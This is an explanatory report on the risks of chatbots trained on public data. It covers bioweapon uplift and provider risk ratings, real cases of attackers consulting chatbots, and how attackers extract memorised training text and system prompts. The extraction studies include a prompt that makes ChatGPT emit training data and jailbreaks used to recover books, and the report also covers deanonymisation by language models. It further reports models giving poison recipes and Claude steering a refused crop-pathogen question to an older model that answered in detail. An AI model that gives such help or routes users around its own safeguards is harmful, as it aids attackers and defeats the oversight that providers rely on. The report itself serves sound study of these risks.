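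In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the US government argued that information could be secret as a whole even if its parts were public. It wanted to stop The Progressive, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, said he had pieced the article together from published material, interviews and government-approved visits to weapons plants. The judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding approaches that don't work.

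Warren's reason is very close to the modern one, since he worried that the article would save time rather than that it would reveal secrets. But the case is a weak precedent. Warren also found that some of the article's important concepts were not public, so he didn't have to decide what to do about an article made entirely of public facts. No higher court settled the question either, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and The Progressive then published the article. Chatbots are also harder to control in practice. The government could read Morland's article before it appeared, and every reader would have got the same text, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user and nobody can review them all beforehand.

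*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of its categories is the *attention hazard*, in which pointing at an idea adds to the risk even though the idea is already known. An attacker who doesn't know which of the countless ways to do harm would work has a long search ahead, and someone who points out the most effective ones shortens it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, described something similar in a 1999 memo, writing that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

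Bostrom's categories explain why Relman found the unrequested parts of the plan so disturbing, but they don't show how large the danger is, because the paper classifies hazards without measuring them. His definition also covers only true information, but chatbots produce a good deal of false information, and a false answer about a weapon may well set an attacker back.

### What the providers do

OpenAI and Anthropic have built this view into their rules for releasing models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that a model reaches "High" capability if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. That help can consist entirely of published information. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) notes that the company was worried about what it calls novice uplift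 and wasn't necessarily predicting new kinds of weapon.

In July 2025 OpenAI applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate other software. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on the product, calls the rating precautionary. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it thought a series of small improvements could push a model past it.

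In the tests behind the rating, seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it might cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. In a separate exercise, weapons specialists found the model good at combining published work on new threats, but saw no significant gain over existing resources in designing one.

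ChatGPT agent can search for information, unlike a plain chatbot. SecureBio's testers found it about as good as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that required retrieving and analysing several sources. On ten questions chosen because they depended on a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Some of its ability to combine facts therefore came from looking them up, which the museum's chatbot can't do.

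But OpenAI didn't limit the rating to products of that kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same precautionary rating to gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* gives a High rating to the models ChatGPT has used for everyday conversation since August 2026. OpenAI may not have kept the rating in place throughout the period between them. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after its release.

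OpenAI trains its models to discuss sensitive biology with the general public only at a high level, leaving out the detail a novice would need. It considers step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting for laboratory work risky. These correspond closely to combination and correction in the tempera example. The policy would make little sense if OpenAI thought only unpublished facts were dangerous.

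Anthropic has two thresholds, and a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could be a real help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new kinds. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic tested the model without the filters it adds for the public, so the results show what the model could do, not what a customer can normally get from it.

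Anthropic describes its CB-1 ratings as conservative, and says of a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to be fully confident that any model has passed the threshold. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

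Schulhoff's exception for a chatbot that invents a new bioweapon corresponds roughly to CB-2. Anthropic already adds special filters at CB-1, where the weapons are known and much of the information is public. It treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model for high-volume work, as having reached CB-1. A museum could sensibly choose a model like that to answer questions about tempera, and it would be relying on the provider's filters to handle biological risks it had never considered.

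These ratings show that two companies that know their models well won't assume public information is harmless. But the ratings are the providers' own precautionary judgements, so they don't prove that the danger is real.

### "Publicly available" as a reply

In April 2026 the same companies responded to actual conversations. Scientists had given the New York Times more than a dozen, most of which the paper didn't print in full for fear of helping an attacker. SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as saying that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. In The Star's fuller text, all three said that the conversations lacked enough detail for someone to cause harm, but only Google said that conversations it had been shown, which came from an earlier version of Gemini, contained publicly available information. OpenAI made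 a similar point about a separate criminal case.

The replies can be consistent with the ratings, because a rating concerns what a model could do without safeguards, while the replies were about particular answers. A model might be able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure and still have given Esvelt something too vague to use. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, relied on this distinction when she said there is an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

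Saying the information was public is a much weaker defence than saying the answer lacked detail. By OpenAI's own definition, an answer could consist entirely of published facts and still be the kind of help that the High rating is about, so a provider that treats public availability as a complete defence contradicts the reasoning behind such a threshold. The claim about detail doesn't have this problem, but whether it is true depends on what was in the conversations.

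The independent evidence on that is mixed. The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies for spreading infection remarkably creative and realistic. Kuhn thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. An anonymous scientist had received 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research, which searches the web before it writes. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Google replied that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the scientist's. This doesn't prove that the first answer was dangerous, since a cautious company may block harmless answers too, but it casts some doubt on an assurance that there was nothing to worry about.

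Another exchange suggests that companies consider a model's abilities as well as the subject when deciding what it may discuss. Claude refused to discuss a microbe that attacks crops and offered to continue the conversation with an older version, which then went into detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Since both versions have information about the microbe, the policy makes sense if the danger depends on how well a model can use the facts. However, the older version still described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to an important crop.

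### People who asked a chatbot first

Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, caused the Cybertruck explosion that Schulhoff mentioned. On 1 January 2025 he shot himself in the vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, moments before it exploded. Seven bystanders had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already public on the internet and that ChatGPT had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Livelsberger had many years of military training, and he could have put the questions that police described to a search engine. He probably could have managed without ChatGPT, but nobody has established that.

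In August 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. Because he had medical training and was arrested before any attack, the case is evidence that would-be attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots make them more successful.

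Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes a reportedly successful attack by the militant group Boko Haram. Members asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and used them in the attack. Pearl thinks a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much. He may well be right, but we can't assume a book would match a chatbot when the advice depends on what went wrong the day before.

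The largest collection of cases comes from the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report, which relied partly on current and former employees of the AI companies. The Journal found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, most of them about poisons. Some received instructions that a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, and US law doesn't require it to. It told the Journal that it refers credible, real-world dangers to the police.

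Relman and Esvelt would predict accurate answers, which make it harder to argue that chatbots produce only plausible nonsense on these subjects. But the experts were checking text, and an accurate answer has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary, adds that people familiar with the conversations couldn't tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbot. People had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions. In one conversation, a user who asked about ricin also mentioned killing his parents. None of the published summaries connects any of these conversations to an attack.

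Hundreds of people is also a very small share of the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT. But the figure includes only those OpenAI noticed, and one serious attacker would matter more than many bored teenagers.

OpenAI can't always tell which kind of user it has found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company's monitoring had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case shows that a provider can recognise a worrying user, as Narayanan and Kapoor hoped, and still not prevent violence, because a ban takes away the user's chatbot without alerting anyone else. Bloomberg's report doesn't establish that anything ChatGPT wrote helped Van Rootselaar.

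## Whether a model trained on public text can reveal private or secret information

Latio's first premise is that a model trained on public data has nothing non-public to return. A provider relies on much the same idea when it calls a dangerous answer public information. The premise is true if "public" means any page a web crawler could open when it visited. It is much more doubtful if "public" means that somebody intended to publish the page, or that the page is still online.

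### How a model comes to store a passage

During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. The model can often improve by learning something general, such as a rule of grammar or the fact that tempera usually contains egg, but a phone number contains nothing general to learn. A model that hasn't stored a ten-digit number can give each digit a probability of only about one in ten, which makes the whole number a one-in-10-billion guess. If training raises the probability of each digit to 99 per cent, the model will produce the complete number about 90 per cent of the time when given the text that came before it. Researchers use the term *memorisation* for the storing of training passages in a form that the model can reproduce.

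A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy adjusts the model in the same direction. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's training data included a page that listed many Reddit links, some dozens of times. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced only a link that occurred 359 times, and only with extra help. OpenAI had run the dataset through the model about 12 times, so a link that occurred 33 times was processed about 400 times during training. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises later research that also found that memorisation increases with model size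 and repetition.

A memorised passage is a problem only if someone can get it out. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage as *extractable* if a person without access to the training data can find an input that makes the model produce it word for word. An easier test is to give the model the text that came before the passage and check whether it continues correctly. Many models do so for about 1 per cent of their training text, but the tester must already have the document.

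Researchers also have to show that a match isn't a coincidence. Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the largest training datasets had been compiled and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They doubled that figure to be safe. The usual minimum is now 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The input also mustn't contain the matching text, since the chatbot could then copy it from there rather than reproduce it from training.

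This standard suits articles and books better than personal details. A phone number or a password is far shorter than 37 words, so a study that counts only long matches will miss it unless it is part of a longer memorised passage.

### What researchers have extracted

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2 and ranked them by several signs of memorisation. One sign was that GPT-2 predicted a text easily but an ordinary file-compression program couldn't shrink it much. Simple repetition couldn't explain why such a text was easy to predict, so it may have been in the training data. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised, and the best combination of methods was right for 67 candidates out of 100.

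Most of the 604 recovered passages were ordinary text, such as news stories, error logs and software licences. But 46 included people's names outside of news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The researchers also recovered the usernames of six people from a chat conversation that appeared in only one training document.

ChatGPT at first seemed much safer than GPT-2. When Nasr and colleagues tried existing methods of extracting training text on it in 2023, it appeared to have memorised almost nothing. They then found an input that made it stop answering like an assistant and produce training text at 150 times its normal rate. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of text from the web, and they estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond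 before publishing. The same input didn't work on any of the other commercial models they tried, but the result shows that training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

More recent work has recovered whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They measured how much of the book was recovered by joining matching stretches separated by tiny differences, discarding any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words, and dividing what remained by the length of the book. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* follow.

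| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly chose books they knew another model had memorised heavily, yet most attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less. The method failed at the first step on a control novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, which is strong evidence that the models were reproducing memorised text rather than composing plausible imitations. The researchers told the companies in September 2025, and in December the method still worked on some systems. These models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may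 not apply to their successors.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reports higher figures than these, with models given extra training on one author's books reproducing up to 85 to 90 per cent of another book. Cooper, who co-wrote the study with Ahmed, accepts that some of the matches are genuine and run to hundreds of words. But the headline figure counts any run of five words, pooled over 100 outputs for every excerpt, and each request included a detailed summary of the excerpt. That produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in it by chance. The paper also has no control like the July 2025 novel. Cooper has a professional interest in how the field measures memorisation, but these objections don't depend on it. A visitor to the museum's chatbot can't give the model extra training, so the paper's results have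 little bearing on plain chatbots.

Harry Potter is also public, and it is quoted and copied all over the web, so its sentences appear many times in a model's training data, whereas a private person's address may appear only once. The book experiments are good evidence that commercial models store long passages and that safeguards don't reliably stop the models from reproducing them, but poor evidence of how often a model will reveal something rare. The experiments bear most directly on copyright. A German court has held that memorised text in a model can itself be an infringing copy, although that ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues reported it.

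### Text that was online without being meant for the public

What a model might have memorised about people depends on what is in its training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. The sample contained credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The researchers confirmed that 168 résumés belonged to people with a public presence online, which implies at least 136,000 in the full collection. Some résumés gave a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

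CommonPool is for training models that work with images, and a model won't necessarily reproduce a document from its training data. But CommonPool's curators took the material from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that also supplies text for language models. Leon (2025) reports in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* that the security company Truffle Security scanned the archive's December 2024 edition and found 11,908 passwords and keys that still worked when the scanner tried them. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in every thousand, mostly because web developers had written them into the code of their sites.

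The scan doesn't fully support the title. Truffle had no access to DeepSeek's training data and didn't test whether any model could reproduce a key. It also makes the scanner it used, so it benefits when people worry about leaked passwords. The repetition is still worrying, because 63 per cent of the keys appeared on more than one page and one appeared 57,029 times, far more often than the links GPT-2 memorised. But a thief who wants working keys would do better to scan the archive, as Truffle did, than to extract them from a chatbot one at a time. The owner of a key can also cancel it, and Truffle helped companies cancel several thousand.

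Nobody can cancel a diagnosis or a home address, and revealing one may violate a person's privacy even if it was already online, which is the usual defense. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it, and that secrecy is only one special case of privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed that the doctor may tell her employer.

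Carlini and colleagues apply the theory to one of their own results. GPT-2 produced a person's full name, postal address, email address, and phone and fax numbers, all correct. The details were online as contact information for a software project, so anyone who found them there would also see why they had been posted. A chatbot that gives the same phone number in reply to an unrelated question leaves out that context. A chatbot can also put a person in a false context. GPT-2 wrote a news story about the real murder of a woman but named a victim of a nightclub shooting as the killer, whereas a search engine would have shown two separate articles.

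Hong and colleagues discuss a related idea from legal scholarship, *practical obscurity*, which holds that people have some protection when information about them is scattered or hard to find, even if anyone could reach it in principle. Collecting the information in one place removes that protection. Laws differ on whether to recognize it. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is publicly accessible, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

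### Deducing what nobody wrote down

A model can also reveal private facts it never stored. Suppose an anonymous forum user complains about a tram strike, a shift that ends at seven in the morning, and cathedral bells that frighten her dog. A stranger could paste her posts into a plain chatbot and ask where she lives and what she does, and it might suggest that she is a nurse in a particular city. Deleting her details from the training data would not prevent this, because the model can infer them from her posts and general facts, such as which cities have both trams and a cathedral.

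Robin Staab and colleagues studied this kind of inference in 2023 and observed that models don't necessarily do it better than a person, but make it much cheaper. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues agree in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), and say that the clues are the same ones a skilled investigator would notice. They went beyond inferring someone's city or job and tried to name the person behind the account.

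In their main test, the researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details, and gave a description of each user to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers point out that people who link to their LinkedIn page haven't tried to hide, so their accounts are easier to identify than most.

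That experiment needed web search, as did smaller ones on Reddit users and on published interviews. The remaining experiments matched accounts without searching the web, but the researchers supplied a database of candidates and software to search it. When matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, this system found 45.1 per cent of the matches with 99 per cent of its answers correct, while an older method without a language model found 0.1 per cent. None of these experiments tested a plain chatbot like the museum's, which could do only the first step, turning a person's posts into a profile. Someone would then have to use the profile to search for the person.

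One of the web-search tests used interviews in which scientists described their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews after removing some details to protect the scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of them and believe they identified nine of the scientists, although they couldn't be certain of every match. A plain chatbot's logs are similar to these interviews. If the museum gave its visitors' conversations to a researcher or an advertising agency with only the names removed, the recipient could use a more capable system to identify some of the visitors.

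### The operator's instructions

The instructions that the museum's staff wrote are much easier to obtain than anything in the training data, because they are in the context of every conversation and the model has to use them to answer. Providers can train a model not to reveal its instructions, but training can't guarantee secrecy, just as it can't guarantee protection against prompt injection. A filter could block replies that quote the instructions exactly, but it would probably miss a translation or a summary. Harang's advice not to count on prompts staying secret is therefore sound even if an operator's provider is careful.

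A visitor who is shown the instructions can't be sure they are genuine, since the model may invent some of them. This uncertainty gives little protection if the real ones contain something valuable. A password is the worst case, because a stranger can check it by trying it. Passwords belong in the surrounding software, which can use them without showing them to the model. An operator might also regret including the largest discount a customer can get by asking, or an unflattering rule about which complaints to ignore. An operator can test its instructions by asking whether it would mind seeing them published on its own website.

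### How much exposure remains

Much of the case for not worrying comes from Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2. They chose that model partly because its training data came from the public web, and they found the text they extracted fairly easily with ordinary web searches. Their method collected whatever the model produced and did not target a particular person. A stalker looking for someone's address would usually do better with a search engine.

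Attackers also have to verify what the model produces, which makes the attack weaker still. Researchers check the output against the original text, but an attacker who needs the model doesn't have the original, and so can't easily tell a memorised address from an invented one. The best ranking method for GPT-2 picked out memorised text about two-thirds of the time without the original, but it used the probabilities the model gave to each token, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't see. Passwords and phone numbers are exceptions, because an attacker can try a password or ring a number.

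The cost of extracting training text is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk than it used to be. Nasr and colleagues paid about two cents for each passage they extracted, and extracting most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini cost less than $3. But the first price is for any passage, and the second is for a book that appeared many times in the training data. Neither study shows what it would cost to extract a particular private person's details, or whether that would be possible at any price.

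For an operator like the museum, memorised training data adds very little risk. None of the text is the museum's, and anyone can ask the same model the same questions on the provider's website. The museum is exposed mainly through its instructions and its conversation logs, both of which it can control. Training the model further on its members' emails would increase the risk, because the model could then memorise those too.

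People named in the data have more reason to worry, though the danger to most of them is probably small. It is greater for someone whose details appear on many pages, and it doesn't require an attacker, because a model can produce memorised text in an ordinary conversation. The exposure may also be hard to undo. If someone persuades a website to take down her old address, search engines will eventually drop it, but a model trained earlier may still have it. GPT-2 had memorised pages that were no longer on the web. Hong and colleagues found that a social media account in one person's name had uploaded an image of a military document containing that person's social security number. Another site had a copy, so even if the first site removed the image, the number might still end up in the next model's training data.

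Providers can reduce the risk of a model revealing personal information by removing duplicate passages and obvious personal details before training, and by filtering the finished model's output. These measures help, but automated cleaning misses a lot. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. A stricter technique, *differential privacy*, limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. It tends to make models less accurate and slower to train. It is also poorly suited to web text, because one person's phone number may be on several pages and the technique would treat each page as a separate record.

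## Whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a search engine does

According to Transformer, early sceptics argued that a language model couldn't tell an attacker anything a search engine couldn't. Almost everyone in the dispute now accepts that most of the facts are available elsewhere, but they disagree about how much a chatbot adds. The risk it adds, called the marginal risk, can be small even when its answers are accurate and alarming.

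Researchers measure uplift by giving some volunteers a chatbot, leaving others without one, and comparing how well the two groups do at a task that resembles part of an attack. They can't measure marginal risk directly, because that would mean giving a chatbot to some would-be attackers but not others and comparing how many people each group harmed. Estimating marginal risk from uplift takes some arithmetic and several guesses.

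### From uplift to risk

Let *A* be the number of people who seriously attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and *H* the harm that one success does. Let *p*₀ be an attacker's chance of success with existing means, and *p*₁ his chance if he also has a chatbot. If the chatbot changes neither the number of people who try nor the damage they do when they succeed, the marginal risk per year is

*A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*.

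All the figures in this table are invented.

| Attack | Attempts a year | Chance without a chatbot | Chance with a chatbot | Harm per success | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Starting an epidemic | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $200 million |
| Starting an epidemic, if it is much harder | 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1.4 in 100 million | $1 trillion | $20,000 |

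In the second row, the chatbot raises each attacker's chance of success by only 0.004 percentage points, but the extra harm is 400 times as great as in the fraud example. Somebody would start an epidemic about once every 2,000 years without chatbots and about once every 1,400 years with them. Nobody could detect that change by counting attacks, so the lack of AI-assisted epidemics so far doesn't prove that the marginal risk is negligible.

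The third row should make people equally cautious about alarming claims. The chatbot gives the attacker the same 40 per cent improvement, but he starts with so little chance of success that it adds almost nothing. A trial can estimate the improvement but not a real attacker's starting chance, because he also has to obtain materials, avoid attention and release whatever he has made.

Chatbots may also increase the number of attempts, since some people might try only because they think a chatbot has made success possible. For a crime that is easy to attempt, like fraud, the number of attempts could matter more than any change in the success rate, because one person with a chatbot can write to many more victims, and in more languages.

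### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of a chatbot's help in a real laboratory. (Shen Zhou Hong is not the Hong who audited CommonPool.) Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

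The participants had five tasks, three of which made up the core of the work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave no equipment training apart from safety training. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the providers' safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested how much the models could help a novice rather than how well the filters worked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

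Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, which on its face means that the chatbots made success slightly less likely.

But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with chatbots doing anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by roughly three-quarters to more than doubling it. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that so few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

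The researchers expected many more people to finish than did. They predicted about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

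The individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed some of them. In the chatbot group, 68.8 per cent of participants kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though it met the standard among participants who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks.

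Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that chatbots help at all is about 85 per cent. This analysis was *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers hadn't committed to it before the trial. Such analyses deserve less weight than planned ones, because researchers who already know the results can choose a method that favours one answer, even without intending to. Here, several versions of the model gave broadly similar estimates. A modest benefit is the best guess from this trial, but there may be no benefit.

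The trial's statistical model estimated that someone with a chatbot was 1.4 times as likely to complete a single task and about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks. The trial therefore doesn't support multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence, which would give 2.7 for three tasks.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker could fail at any of these, and a chatbot might help with some. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

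### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge holds attackers back. On this view, a chatbot can explain a procedure well, but a beginner will still fail to carry it out in the lab.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concentrated on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them in the laboratory. A chatbot ought to be most useful for choosing the pieces, because that step can be done entirely on a computer.

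In the chatbot group, 60 people requested materials for this task and 12 succeeded. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 requested the right materials. The notebooks show, however, that many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and another four were using an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a workable approach. The success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent. Counting all 56 as having chosen correctly lowers the rate to 21 per cent and makes it look as if most people knew what to do and then failed at the bench.

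Much of the failure therefore came before the work required manual skill, and the chatbots often caused it by giving wrong advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with chatbots first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to choose correctly. This task was the only one of the five in which the internet group had the higher success rate.

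Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 participants had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those 29 may also have been more careful at the bench. According to the reanalysis, nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Giving an old question to a new model is also much easier than giving the model to a new group of novices for eight weeks. A larger effect with current models seems likely from this evidence, but nobody has observed one in a laboratory trial of this kind.

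A week or so earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by another group at SecureBio (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), had argued that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure small amounts of liquid accurately in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way that no manual describes takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, it notes that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition in engineering living things.

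The trial supports some of this. Its organisers expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. The degrees and the competition are weaker evidence, since most of those students had teachers. The argument depends most on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. Outsiders will struggle to check that claim, because a convincing demonstration would have to describe the route.

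If Jia and colleagues are right, attackers are better off than people assumed even without a chatbot. This raises *p*₀ in the formula but doesn't by itself make chatbots more helpful. It does mean that knowing what to do accounts for more of the remaining difficulty, and the reanalysis suggests that models have recently improved at this. Someone who thinks bench skills are the main obstacle has much less reason to worry about better advice from chatbots.

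### When the task is on a computer

A trial published in the same month as Active Site's had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that could be done on a computer. Most of the researchers were at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single longer task, either with or without chatbots. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

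Novices with chatbots were accurate a little over 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an *odds ratio*, although it is reported as the increase in accuracy. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio overstates the change in accuracy unless success is rare in both groups. The improvement is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies well above one. On this kind of task, the evidence for uplift is much firmer than any from the laboratory.

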